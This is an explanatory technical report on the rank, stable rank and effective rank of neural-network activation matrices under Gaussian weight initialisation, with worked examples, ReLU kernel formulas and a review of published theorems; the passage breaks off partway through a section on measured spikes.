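# Rank and spread of neural-network activations under random Gaussian weights

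## What is a post-activation matrix, and how are its rank and spread measured?

A neural network is a chain of layers. The simplest kind, the fully connected layer, multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix of weights, then applies the same fixed function, called the activation function, to each number in the result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful. The weights need starting values, and the standard choice is to draw each one independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero. This is called Gaussian initialisation.

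A post-activation matrix collects an untrained layer's outputs for a fixed set of inputs. Its rank is the number of independent directions it has, and its spread is how evenly the data are distributed over them. Some results about rank and spread are theorems from random matrix theory and others come from experiments. They are relevant to which deep networks can be trained.

### The matrix Y = σ(WX)

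Take n inputs, each a list of d numbers, and write them side by side as the columns of a matrix X with d rows and n columns. A layer of m neurons has a weight matrix W with m rows and d columns, one row per neuron; m is the width of the layer. The product WX has one entry for each pair of neuron and input, namely the weighted sum that this neuron forms from that input. Apply the activation function σ to each entry separately and the result is the post-activation matrix Y = σ(WX), which is m by n. A column of Y is the layer's representation of one input, and a row is one neuron's response to all of them. The best-known σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. Another is tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. (Practical layers often add a constant, the bias, to each weighted sum. The formula leaves it out.)

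Here is a case small enough to check by hand, with three inputs x₁ = (1, 0), x₂ = (0, 1) and x₃ = (1, 1), three neurons, and ReLU:

| Weights of the neuron | Row of WX | Row of Y |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| (−1, 3) | −1, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 2 |
| (1, −2) | 1, −2, −1 | 1, 0, 0 |

Because x₃ = x₁ + x₂, the third column of WX is the sum of the other two. WX therefore has only two independent columns, and no choice of W could give it a third. After ReLU, the columns of Y are (2, 0, 1), (0, 3, 0) and (1, 2, 0), which are linearly independent. So the activation function can create directions that the data did not have. Singular values are needed to judge whether those directions are large enough to matter.

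### Singular values and the Gram matrix

The columns of Y are n arrows from the origin of an m-dimensional space, and together they form a data cloud. For any direction, we can project every arrow onto it, square the projections and add them up. The direction with the largest total is the main direction of the cloud, and the square root of that total is the largest singular value, s₁. Repeating the search among directions perpendicular to those already found gives s₂, then s₃, and so on. The singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … are the lengths of the cloud along these directions, and there are at most as many of them as the smaller of m and n. Their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all entries of Y, called the energy. For the matrix above, the singular values are about 3.67, 2.32 and 0.35, so the cloud has a nonzero length along the direction that ReLU created, but it is about ten times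 shorter than the longest one.

The search measures lengths from the origin, not from the centre of the cloud. A tight cloud far from the origin therefore has one very large singular value, and the corresponding direction points roughly toward the cloud's centre. Real activation matrices tend to have one dominant direction. Pennington and Worah (2017), in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, interpret the singular values of Y as measuring how much a layer stretches and distorts its input signals. They warn that very skewed singular values are a form of poor conditioning likely to impede learning.

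The Gram matrix YᵀY is an n by n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the representations of inputs i and j. In the example, the diagonal entries are 5, 9 and 5, the representations of x₁ and x₂ have inner product 0, and those of x₂ and x₃ have inner product 6. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are the squared singular values of Y, so everything below about rank and spread depends on Y only through this matrix, which stays the same size however wide the layer gets. The kernel matrix K is the average of YᵀY/m over the random weights, where m is the layer's width, and YᵀY/m converges to K as m grows.

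### Why study weights that have learned nothing?

Random networks are studied mostly because training starts from them. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, points out that nearly all training algorithms in use are variants of gradient descent from a random start. Some very wide networks can fit the data without any single weight moving much, so their statistics at initialisation govern their behaviour throughout training, although Hanin attaches caveats about network size and the initialisation scheme.

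Some current large models start with Gaussian weights. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose parameters are all initially drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, cut off at three standard deviations. The standard deviation is 0.5 divided by the square root of the model dimension, which is the length of the vector that represents each token. For DeepSeek-V3's dimension of 7,168, this formula gives 0.006, close to the standard deviation DeepSeek-V3 uses. *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* (2025) lists the uniform distribution as the other standard choice and as the default in PyTorch, a widely used programming library.

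The choice of weight distribution has a limited effect in wide networks. By Hanin's theorem, the outputs of a network with random weights become Gaussian as its hidden layers grow wide, for any weight distribution with mean zero, finite moments and a suitably scaled variance. The first layer is a partial exception because the input dimension d stays fixed, so the effect of non-Gaussian weights in that layer remains however wide the hidden layers are.

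Random weights also serve as a control, because whatever a network does without learning comes from its architecture. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) made this argument early in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*. Their single-layer convolutional network with random filters reached 95.2% accuracy on the object-recognition benchmark NORB, in the range of trained methods at the time. Learning helped more on greyscale images from CIFAR-10, where the best trained architecture reached 59.5% and the best random one reached 53.2%.

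Researchers still use the same control, and its results still vary with the problem. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) studies networks that classify events in a type of particle detector. A linear classifier on top of a random network did much better than always guessing the most common class. In all 16 combinations of architecture and task, this improvement was larger than the further gain from training the network.

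In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the weights in the blocks of eight trained models with random numbers, in 156 runs across several schemes and scales. They measured the spread of token representations within a document from layer to layer. All eight trained models settled in one small region, with a spread of about 117 directions. Most random versions drifted away from it, towards very few directions when the initial weights were small and towards a noisy spread over many when they were large. Untrained models are therefore not a single baseline, and any comparison with one has to state the scale of its random weights.

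The remaining reason to study random weights is that they are easier to analyze. If the rows of W are independent draws, then for fixed X the rows of Y are also independent, because each row applies one neuron's weights to the same data. YᵀY is then a sum of m independent random matrices, one per neuron, and probability theory has many tools for analyzing such sums. Training removes this independence because every neuron's weights come to depend on the same data and on one another.

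### Four measures of rank and spread

The exact rank is the number of nonzero singular values, or equivalently the largest number of linearly independent columns. If it equals n, a linear readout of the layer can match any n target values. The rank does not reflect the size of the nonzero singular values, so one of 0.000001 counts as much as one of 1,000. In floating-point arithmetic, the computed rank also depends on the tolerance below which the computer treats a number as zero.

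Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a real-valued replacement for rank. They scale the singular values to sum to one, treat the result as a probability distribution, and take the exponential of its entropy (a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is). If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. Their example is a 4 by 4 matrix of correlations between four quantities in a ring, with correlation ρ between neighbours and ρ² between opposites. Its exact rank is 4 for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1, but its effective rank is 4 at ρ = 0 and only about 1.5 at ρ = 0.9. They also relate effective rank to compression, as the average number of coefficients per vector that one has to keep when expanding products of many independent random vectors whose variances are the singular values.

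The participation ratio and the stable rank are both computed from the squared singular values. Let qᵢ be the i-th largest squared singular value divided by the sum of them all. The participation ratio is 1/Σqᵢ² and the stable rank is 1/q₁. The participation ratio also equals r/(1 + v/μ²), where r is the exact rank and μ and v are the mean and variance of the nonzero squared singular values, so it equals the exact rank when those values are all equal and is smaller otherwise. The stable rank goes back to Rudelson and Vershynin's *Sampling from large matrices* (2007). Unlike the exact rank, it changes continuously with the matrix, as *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) notes, so rounding errors have little effect on it.

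Now take ten singular values, one equal to 10 and nine equal to 1:

| Measure | Formula | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of sᵢ > 0 | 10 | In how many directions do the data extend at all? |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = sᵢ/Σsⱼ | 5.7 | Over how many directions is length spread, small ones included? |
| Participation ratio | (Σsᵢ²)²/Σsᵢ⁴ | 1.2 | Over how many directions is energy spread? |
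| Stable rank | Σsᵢ²/s₁² | 1.1 | How large is the total energy, in units of the longest direction? |

The long direction holds 100 of the 109 units of energy but only 10 of the 19 units of length, which is why the effective rank is 5.7 while the stable rank and participation ratio are near 1. The order in the table, stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ effective rank ≤ exact rank, holds for every matrix. Conversely, a lemma in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) implies that the participation ratio is at most the square of the stable rank, so when the stable rank is small, the participation ratio is too.

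A matrix can have a small stable rank and a large effective rank. If one singular value is 100 and ten thousand others are 1, the stable rank is 2, the participation ratio is 4, and the effective rank is about 9,650 out of a possible 10,001. Depending on the measure, one could correctly call this matrix nearly one-dimensional or nearly full-rank. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) therefore reports both the stable rank and the effective rank. The stable rank depends on how much a single direction dominates and hardly at all on how the small remainder is distributed, while the effective rank reflects the remainder but can miss the dominant direction. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, also uses both.

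The gap between exact rank and the softer measures also appears in real networks. In *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022) computed both kinds of measure for the connection matrices of 679 networks, from brains to social networks. The exact rank was often comparable to the number of nodes, while the stable rank was generally below a tenth of that number.

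A raw value is also hard to interpret without the size of the matrix, because none of the four measures can exceed the smaller of m and n. A participation ratio of 3, for example, is the maximum for three inputs. For that reason, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) divides the effective rank of activations by their dimension before comparing models, and finds that larger models have lower normalized values.

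### The same names for different quantities

The terminology is inconsistent and has misled careful readers. Thibeault and colleagues list seven quantities that are all treated as "effective rank". *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* uses the name for two of them, which this report calls the stable rank and the participation ratio. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) classes the participation ratio as a kind of stable rank and notes that statisticians usually reserve "effective rank" for the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, which for the Gram matrix is the stable rank of Y. Rudelson and Vershynin called that quantity the "numerical rank". *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio.

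Sources differ on which numbers go into the entropy. Roy and Vetterli use the singular values of the matrix, but *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) presents their measure with eigenvalues. If those are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, they are the squares of the singular values of Y, and the same formula gives 1.6 instead of 5.7 for the ten-value example.

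Subtracting the average representation first, known as centring, can change the numbers just as much. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which re-examines how similar language models' answers are, computes its measures on centred data because the shared mean direction would otherwise dominate the spectrum. If the long direction in the ten-value example came entirely from the mean, centring would remove it and all four measures would equal 9.

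From here on, each of the four names has only the meaning given in the table. All four refer to the singular values of Y, without centring unless the text says so. Results from papers that use other conventions are restated in these terms.

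## What does one layer of Gaussian weights do to a fixed set of inputs?

If the inputs X are fixed and the entries of W are drawn independently from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the matrix Y = σ(WX) is random. But when the width m is well above the number of inputs n, the scaled Gram matrix YᵀY/m is close to the kernel matrix K, which depends only on the inputs and the activation function. For ReLU, K has a short formula.

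### From one neuron to the kernel matrix

The row of Y that belongs to a neuron with weight vector w is

y = (σ(w·x₁), σ(w·x₂), …, σ(w·xₙ)).

Every neuron draws its w from the same distribution, so the rows of Y are m independent copies of one random vector with n entries. The columns, however, depend on one another. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, every neuron gives nearly the same output for both, so the first two columns of Y are nearly equal.

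Each entry of YᵀY/m is then an average, over m independent neurons, of the product of a neuron's responses to inputs i and j. By the law of large numbers it converges to the expected value of that product, which is the matching entry of K:

Kᵢⱼ = E[σ(w·xᵢ) σ(w·xⱼ)].

The numbers w·xᵢ and w·xⱼ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their variances are the squared lengths of the two inputs, and their covariance is the inner product xᵢ·xⱼ. Kᵢⱼ therefore depends only on the two lengths and the angle between them. Rotating the whole data set or placing it in a space with more dimensions leaves K unchanged.

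X can be raw data or the output of lower layers. At initialisation, a layer's weights are independent of the weights in the layers below, so that output can be treated as fixed.

Neal (1996) introduced the limit of infinitely many random neurons in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, to study what functions a network represents before it has seen any data. With a random Gaussian readout on top of Y/√m, the network's output converges as m grows to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The covariance between its values at two inputs is the matching entry of K. Neal proved that the limit exists but, as Williams noted in *Computing with infinite networks*, gave no formula for the covariance. Williams then calculated it for some activation functions. K is called the random features kernel in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks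 in Kernel Regimes* (2020), and the conjugate kernel or the NNGP (neural network Gaussian process) kernel in other papers. The neural tangent kernel is a different matrix, which describes how a very wide network changes during training.

### The formula for ReLU

For ReLU the expected value has a closed form. If x and x′ are at angle θ (in radians), then

K(x, x′) = |x||x′| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / (2π).

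This formula belongs to the family of arc-cosine kernels, which Cho and Saul introduced in 2009 and review in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011). Their version of the formula is twice as large, so that an input keeps its length.

The formula can be derived in the plane of x and x′, because only the part of w in that plane affects the two responses. This part is a two-dimensional Gaussian vector whose direction is uniform on the circle and whose squared length averages 2, independently of the direction. Both responses are positive only when the vector is within 90 degrees of both inputs, which happens on an arc of width π − θ. Integrating the product of the cosines of its angles with x and x′ over this arc and dividing by 2π gives (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(4π). Multiplying by 2 for the mean squared length, and by |x||x′|, gives the formula.

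For inputs of length 1 it takes these values:

| Angle between the inputs | K(x, x′) | Cosine between the representations | Angle between the representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | 1 | 0° |
| 60° | 0.304 | 0.61 | 52° |
| 90° | 0.159 | 0.32 | 71° |
| 120° | 0.054 | 0.11 | 84° |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 90° |

Three of the rows are easy to check without the formula. At 0 degrees the two responses are equal, so K is the average square of ReLU's output, which is half the average square of a standard Gaussian, or 1/2. At 90 degrees the responses are independent, so K is the square of ReLU's average output, (1/√(2π))² = 1/(2π). At 180 degrees one response is zero whenever the other is positive, so K is 0.

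The layer thus brings perpendicular inputs closer together and makes opposite inputs perpendicular. It barely changes the distance between inputs that are already close, as Cho and Saul's geometric analysis shows for the ReLU kernel in their scaling. The step function, which outputs 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, separates close inputs much more. If representations are scaled to length 1, two unit inputs at an angle of 0.01 radians (about half a degree) end up at squared distance 0.0001 under ReLU and 0.0064 under the step function. Near-duplicates in the data therefore remain near-duplicates after a ReLU layer, and they produce very small singular values in Y.

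For the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from the small example above, K has 0.5, 0.5 and 1 on its diagonal. Its entry for the first two inputs is 0.159, and its entry for either of them with the third is 0.534. The eigenvalues are about 1.60, 0.34 and 0.06. Without an activation function, K would be XᵀX, with eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0. ReLU therefore raises the rank from 2 to 3, but the new direction holds just under 3 per cent of the energy, and increasing the width will not make that share larger.

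Changing the scale of the initial weights does not help either. Weights with variance s² multiply the whole ReLU kernel by s², which does not affect the four measures of rank and spread because they are all ratios or counts. *Sparsity-depth Tradeoff in Infinitely Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2023) derives the ReLU kernel formula, including this factor, from a more general kernel for ReLUs with a threshold, as the special case in which half of the neurons respond to any given input.

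### Splitting the energy with Hermite polynomials

Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, derive another expression for the same kernel that makes clear how K's energy divides between directions, which the exact closed form does not. They write the activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, σ(z) = a₀h₀(z) + a₁h₁(z) + a₂h₂(z) + …, where the first three polynomials are h₀(z) = 1, h₁(z) = z and h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2. These polynomials are orthonormal under the Gaussian distribution, which means that the average of hⱼ(z)hₖ(z) over a standard Gaussian z is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Each coefficient aₖ is therefore the average of σ(z)hₖ(z).

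Orthonormality extends to correlated pairs in a convenient way. If z and z′ are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, then the average of hⱼ(z)hₖ(z′) is ρᵏ if j = k and 0 otherwise. For inputs of length 1, the numbers w·x and w·x′ are exactly such a pair, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. When we multiply the expansions of σ(w·x) and σ(w·x′) and take the average, every cross term vanishes and what remains is

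K(x, x′) = a₀² + a₁²ρ + a₂²ρ² + a₃²ρ³ + …

Setting ρ = 1 gives the average energy per neuron and input, a₀² + a₁² + a₂² + …, where aₖ² is the part from degree k.

For ReLU the series is 1/(2π) + ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …, which sums to 1/2 at ρ = 1. (Daniely and colleagues list it for √2 times ReLU, which doubles every term.) At ρ = 1 the constant term is 0.159, the linear term is 0.25 and the rest add up to 0.091, which are 32, 50 and 18 per cent of the energy. Setting ρ = −1 confirms the 0.091. The series must be zero there, since opposite inputs never activate the same neuron. ReLU is half the identity plus half the absolute value, so all terms except the linear one have even powers and are the same at ρ = −1 as at ρ = 1. The rest therefore add up to 1/4 − 1/(2π).

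In matrix form, for n inputs of length 1, the three parts do very different things:

- The constant part is 1/(2π) in every entry. Such a matrix has rank one, so 32 per cent of the energy lies along a single direction, whatever the data are. The stable-rank bound of π in the next section comes from this part.
- The linear part is XᵀX/4, a scaled copy of the Gram matrix of the inputs. It has the same rank as X and the same spread.
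- The rest consists of entrywise powers of XᵀX, from the square upwards. Raising a cosine of 0.1 to the second power gives 0.01, while the diagonal stays at 1. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular, this part is close to 0.091 times the identity matrix, which spreads its energy evenly over all n directions.

Scaling ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so the same split holds for inputs of any length. The constant part becomes |x||x′|/(2π), which still gives a rank-one matrix.

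*Deformed Semicircle Law and Concentration of Nonlinear Random Matrices* (Wang and Zhu, 2021) treats centred activation functions and inputs of length close to 1. It keeps the first three entrywise powers of XᵀX in the power series and replaces the higher ones with a multiple of the identity. If every cosine between different inputs is at most ε in absolute value, then each off-diagonal entry of the fourth power is at most ε⁴, and the off-diagonal entries in a row sum to at most nε⁴. The approximation is accurate when the inputs are close enough to perpendicular that nε⁴ tends to zero as n grows. Points drawn at random from a sphere satisfy this condition when d and n are comparable, because their largest cosine is of order √(log n / n). Data sets whose inputs all resemble one another do not satisfy it. The power series still holds for them, but many more terms matter.

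Other activation functions divide their energy differently. The shares below are for inputs of length 1 and weights of variance 1:

| Activation function | Constant | Linear | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 32% | 50% | 18% |
| Step (1 or 0) | 50% | 32% | 18% |
| Sign (1 or −1) | 0 | 64% | 36% |
| tanh | 0 | 93% | 7% |
| Identity | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The row for the sign function follows from its kernel, (2/π) arcsin ρ, which appears in *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements* (Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski, 2026). The row for tanh holds only at this scale. For much shorter inputs, tanh is almost linear, so nearly all of its energy is in the linear part. For much longer inputs, it is almost the sign function, and its linear and nonlinear shares approach 64 and 36 per cent. The scale of the initial weights therefore affects rank and spread for tanh, but not for ReLU.

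K contains only the squares of the coefficients, so different activation functions can have the same kernel. For example, ReLU has the same kernel as its mirror image, which sets positive inputs to zero and reverses the sign of negative ones.

### How wide is wide enough?

The number of neurons needed depends on what has to be accurate. A single entry of YᵀY/m approaches its mean quickly as the number of neurons m grows. For two perpendicular unit inputs and ReLU, the product of one neuron's two responses has mean 0.159 and standard deviation 0.47, so the average over 1,000 neurons is typically off by 0.015, about a tenth of the mean. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) plots samples from a random network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units alongside the theoretical ReLU curve.

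Daniely and colleagues prove that, for one ReLU layer, a width proportional to log(1/δ)/ε² is enough for a given entry to be within ε of its limit with probability at least 1 − δ. This width does not depend on n or d. Requiring all entries to be accurate at once adds only a term logarithmic in n to the numerator. For example, 10,000 inputs form about 50 million pairs, and the natural logarithm of 50 million is below 18.

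Accurate entries do not guarantee accurate singular values, because n² small errors can add up. For example, when m < n, YᵀY has rank at most m, so at least n − m of its eigenvalues are zero, even if all its entries are close to their limits. The ReLU kernel matrix of inputs that point in different directions may have no zero eigenvalues.

Wang and Zhu bound the error of the whole matrix, measured by its spectral norm, which is the largest amount by which it can stretch a vector of length 1. Suppose that the inputs have length 1, the activation function is centred, and its slope never exceeds 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − 4e⁻²ⁿ,

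‖YᵀY/m − K‖ ≤ C ‖X‖² (√(n/m) + n/m),

where ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of X and C is a universal constant. An error of ε thus needs a width of order n/ε² when ‖X‖ is bounded, and halving the error takes four times as many neurons. Up to the constant, this cannot be improved. Wang and Zhu show that the difference YᵀY/m − K, multiplied by √(m/n), has eigenvalues that settle into a fixed distribution as n and m/n grow, so the error really is of order √(n/m). Their simulations use widths around 100 times the number of inputs, for example 1,000 inputs of dimension 1,000 and 100,000 neurons. If m and n instead grow in proportion, the error does not go away, and the singular values follow a limit law of their own, the subject of a later section.

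Plain ReLU is not centred, but one can subtract its average output, 0.399, and apply the theorem to the remainder. Without the subtraction, the absolute error is larger because random fluctuations multiply the large component that all representations share. For n unit inputs, this error is of order n/√m. The largest eigenvalue of K is at least n/(2π), so the error relative to that eigenvalue is of order 1/√m, and a few hundred neurons are enough to estimate the eigenvalue well even for a very large data set.

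The smallest eigenvalue is the hardest to estimate, because an error that is negligible beside the largest one can exceed it. Becchetti and colleagues bound it from below for uncentred activation functions. Let θ be an angle such that every two inputs are at least θ and at most π − θ apart. For ReLU, a width of order n/θ³, up to logarithmic factors, guarantees that the smallest eigenvalue of YᵀY/m is at least a quarter of that of K. Their proof discards the rare neurons with very large responses, which would otherwise prevent concentration, and shows that the loss is small. The sign function's responses all have the same size, so this step is unnecessary and θ³ improves to θ. (They call the property "stable rank lifting", which is unrelated to the stable rank.) For ReLU, this width grows quickly as inputs become nearly parallel, and at θ = 0.1 the factor 1/θ³ is already 1,000. The width is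 sufficient, but smaller layers may do as well on particular data.

### Exchanging the weights and the inputs

Some theorems about activations instead assume fixed weights and Gaussian inputs. The columns of Y are then independent copies of one random vector, and the rows depend on one another. By the law of large numbers, YYᵀ/n converges as n grows. This is the m by m matrix of inner products between neurons' activations, divided by n. These theorems describe how a given network responds to typical data, whereas theorems with fixed inputs and random weights describe how a typical untrained network responds to given data.

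Mathematically the two settings are the same. The entry of WX for neuron i and input j is the inner product wᵢ·xⱼ, which is symmetric in the two vectors. Because σ acts on each entry separately,

σ(WX)ᵀ = σ(XᵀWᵀ).

The right-hand side is the post-activation matrix of a layer whose weight matrix is Xᵀ and whose inputs are the columns of Wᵀ. In the small example, the first neuron had weights (2, −1) and outputs 2, 0 and 1 on the three inputs. After transposing, the three old inputs are the weights of three neurons, and (2, −1) is an input whose representation is (2, 0, 1). Transposing a matrix doesn't change its singular values, so all four measures of rank and spread stay the same.

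Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, obtain one of their theorems from another in this way. They first take fixed weights and Gaussian inputs and bound the stable rank of a ReLU layer by a number slightly above π. The case of fixed inputs and Gaussian weights then needs only a transposition. To carry the statement over, one has to exchange m and n, and also W and X, everywhere. In the original theorem the probability of failure decreases exponentially with the number of inputs, so after the exchange it decreases exponentially with the width. (The printed theorem for Gaussian weights still has n in the exponent, where the exchange gives m.)

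The same exchange converts a bound that Davis and Drusvyatskiy use for samples of data into one for the width of a layer. Let r be the sum of the eigenvalues of K divided by the largest eigenvalue. When the layer is wide enough, the error of YᵀY/m, as a fraction of that largest eigenvalue, is of order √(r/m). This bound has r where Wang and Zhu's has n, and r is much smaller than n when one direction dominates, as it does for ReLU. The bound requires a condition on how widely the responses vary in each direction compared with K. The constant that Davis and Drusvyatskiy can guarantee from this condition gets worse as the smallest eigenvalue of K shrinks, so the bound may be weak for data with near-duplicates.

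When both X and W are Gaussian, as in Pennington and Worah's analysis, either matrix can be read as the weights. Otherwise, transposition turns a result about Gaussian inputs into one about Gaussian weights only if the Gaussian matrix is a direct factor of the product inside σ. In a two-layer network σ(W₂σ(W₁X)) with fixed weights and Gaussian inputs X, X is inside the inner σ, so the transposed expression is not a layer with Gaussian weights. Theorems about realistic data do not carry over to Gaussian initialisation either, since transposing them would give neurons whose weights are distributed like photographs, for example. Transposition also changes what centring means, because subtracting the average representation over inputs becomes subtracting each input's average response over the neurons.

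## Why do ReLU activations concentrate in one direction?

ReLU never outputs a negative number, so every column of Y contains only zeros and positive entries and points partly along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). In a wide layer with Gaussian weights, the angle between the column and this vector is close to 56 degrees, whatever the input. The entries of the column for input x average |x|/√(2π) and their squares average |x|²/2, so the cosine of the angle is (1/√(2π))/(1/√2) = 1/√π ≈ 0.56. By contrast, two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular.

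The squared cosine between a column and the all-ones vector is 1/π, so about 32 per cent of every column's squared length lies along that vector. This is the 32 per cent in the constant part of K. The largest squared singular value must be at least this share of the sum of all the squared singular values, so the stable rank of a wide ReLU layer cannot exceed π, apart from a small random error. This large singular value is called the mean spike.

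### The bound of π

The same argument works for other activation functions if we start from the kernel matrix. Let y be a random row of Y. The eigenvalues of K add up to E|y|². The largest eigenvalue is the maximum of E[(y·u)²] over all vectors u of length 1. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so E[(y·u)²] ≥ (E[y]·u)². If u points in the direction of E[y], the right-hand side is |E[y]|². In the wide limit, then,

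stable rank ≤ E|y|² / |E[y]|².

For ReLU, the numerator is Σ|xⱼ|²/2 and the denominator is Σ|xⱼ|²/(2π). The sum Σ|xⱼ|² cancels, so the ratio is exactly π for any set of inputs.

How close the stable rank comes to π depends on the inputs. It is 1 if they are all identical, and 2 if half are copies of x and half are copies of −x, because K then has two equal nonzero eigenvalues. For many evenly spread inputs, it is π²/4 (about 2.47) on a circle and 8/3 on an ordinary sphere. It approaches π on spheres of high dimension, where almost all pairs of inputs are nearly perpendicular.

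The direction of E[y] is (|x₁|, |x₂|, …, |xₙ|), which depends only on the lengths of the inputs. If all the inputs have the same length, the component along the spike is the same for each of them and does not help to tell them apart. Davis and Drusvyatskiy accordingly write that these spikes "need not carry task-relevant signal".

The cancellation also works for other functions that turn a rescaled input into a rescaled output:

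- The absolute value gives π/2.
- Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope a instead of replacing them by zero, gives π(1 + a²)/(1 − a)². That is 3.2 for a = 0.01 and 3.9 for a = 0.1.
- The square of ReLU gives 6.

### The theorems for finite matrices

Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove versions of the bound for matrices of finite size. Their Theorem 2.6 takes any fixed weight matrix W, an input matrix X with independent standard Gaussian entries, and ReLU. For any ε₁ and ε₂ between 0 and 1, the stable rank of Y is at most

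π(1 + ε₁)/(1 − ε₂)²

with probability at least 1 − 4 exp(−c n min{ε₁², ε₂² st(W)}), where st(W) is the stable rank of W and c is a positive constant. The two tolerances cover two ways in which a sample can differ from its average: the total energy can be too large (ε₁), and the mean vector can be too short (ε₂). If both are 0.1, the bound is 4.27.

Theorem 2.7 is the one that applies to Gaussian initialisation. The data and the weights of all earlier layers are arbitrary but fixed, and only the last layer's weights are Gaussian. The bound is the same, except that the stable rank of the layer's input matrix replaces st(W). At initialisation, the theorem therefore applies to each layer of a deep random ReLU network in turn.

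The exponent should contain the width m instead of the printed n because the proof transposes Y. A small example confirms that n cannot be right.

With four neurons and four perpendicular inputs of length 1, WX has 16 independent Gaussian entries. With probability 1/65,536, the four diagonal entries are positive and the other twelve are negative, so Y is diagonal. If its diagonal entries are also nearly equal, its stable rank is close to 4. For small ε₁ and ε₂, the bound therefore fails with a fixed positive probability. Repeating every input r times increases the number of inputs from 4 to 4r but only multiplies all squared singular values of X and Y by r, so the stable ranks and the probability of failure stay the same. If the printed theorem were true, that probability would shrink to zero as r grows. Adding neurons does make failure less likely, as the corrected exponent requires.

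A stable rank is never below 1, so in the corrected theorem the probability of failure is at most 4 exp(−c m min{ε₁², ε₂²}), regardless of the number and dimension of the inputs. This bound does not determine a concrete width, because the paper does not give a value for c.

Another theorem in the paper covers the activation function σ(t) = t² at any depth, with fixed weights and Gaussian inputs. For one layer, its bound on the stable rank is already above 170,000, while the ratio of averages is only 3. Davis and Drusvyatskiy say they never observe such a bad dependence on depth in experiments.

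### One hundred perpendicular inputs

A low stable rank doesn't determine how the energy is spread over the other directions. For 100 perpendicular inputs of length 1 in the wide limit, K has 0.5 on the diagonal and 1/(2π) = 0.159 everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue is 0.5 + 99 × 0.159, or about 16.3, and the other 99 are all 0.5 − 0.159, or about 0.34. The cloud of representations is therefore about seven times as long in the direction of the largest eigenvalue as in any other. Yet that direction holds only about a third of the energy, and the rest is spread evenly over the other 99.

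The four measures therefore give very different numbers, and the differences grow with the number of inputs:

| Perpendicular inputs | Exact rank | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 5.2 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 100 | 93 | 9.1 | 3.08 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 956 | 9.8 | 3.13 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,780 | 9.9 | 3.14 |

As the number of inputs grows, the stable rank approaches π and the participation ratio approaches π². The effective rank stays close to the number of inputs, because the many small singular values sum to far more than the largest one.

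Davis and Drusvyatskiy write that their results immediately imply an "effective rank" of order log(d). They use the term as it is used in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2021), which conjectures that deeper networks are biased towards solutions whose embeddings have lower effective rank.

The remark is false under Roy and Vetterli's definition of effective rank, the exponential of the entropy. For 100 perpendicular inputs in 100 dimensions, the effective rank is 93, while log(d) is 4.6. For 10,000 perpendicular inputs in 10,000 dimensions, the effective rank is 9,780, while log(d) is 9.2.

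However, the code on the project page of *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* returns the entropy itself, without the exponential. The entropy of k singular values is at most ln k, so the entropy of any matrix with d rows or columns is at most ln d. In the example the entropy is 4.54, which is indeed of order log(d), but the maximum is 4.61, so the spectrum is almost flat.

According to Davis and Drusvyatskiy, Huh and colleagues look at Gram matrices, which lowers the effective rank because squaring the singular values gives the spike more weight. The exponential of the entropy of the squared singular values is 42 for 100 inputs and about 1,000 for 10,000 inputs. It grows roughly like n to the power 0.68, still much faster than a logarithm.

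### Predicted and measured spikes

Everett checked the bound for five activation functions, including GELU and SiLU, which are smooth relatives of ReLU. GELU multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard Gaussian is below t, and SiLU multiplies t by 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). For each activation function σ, Everett compared the predicted value, E[σ²]/E[σ]² for a standard Gaussian input, with the stable rank of randomly initialised layers of width 256, averaged over three random seeds.

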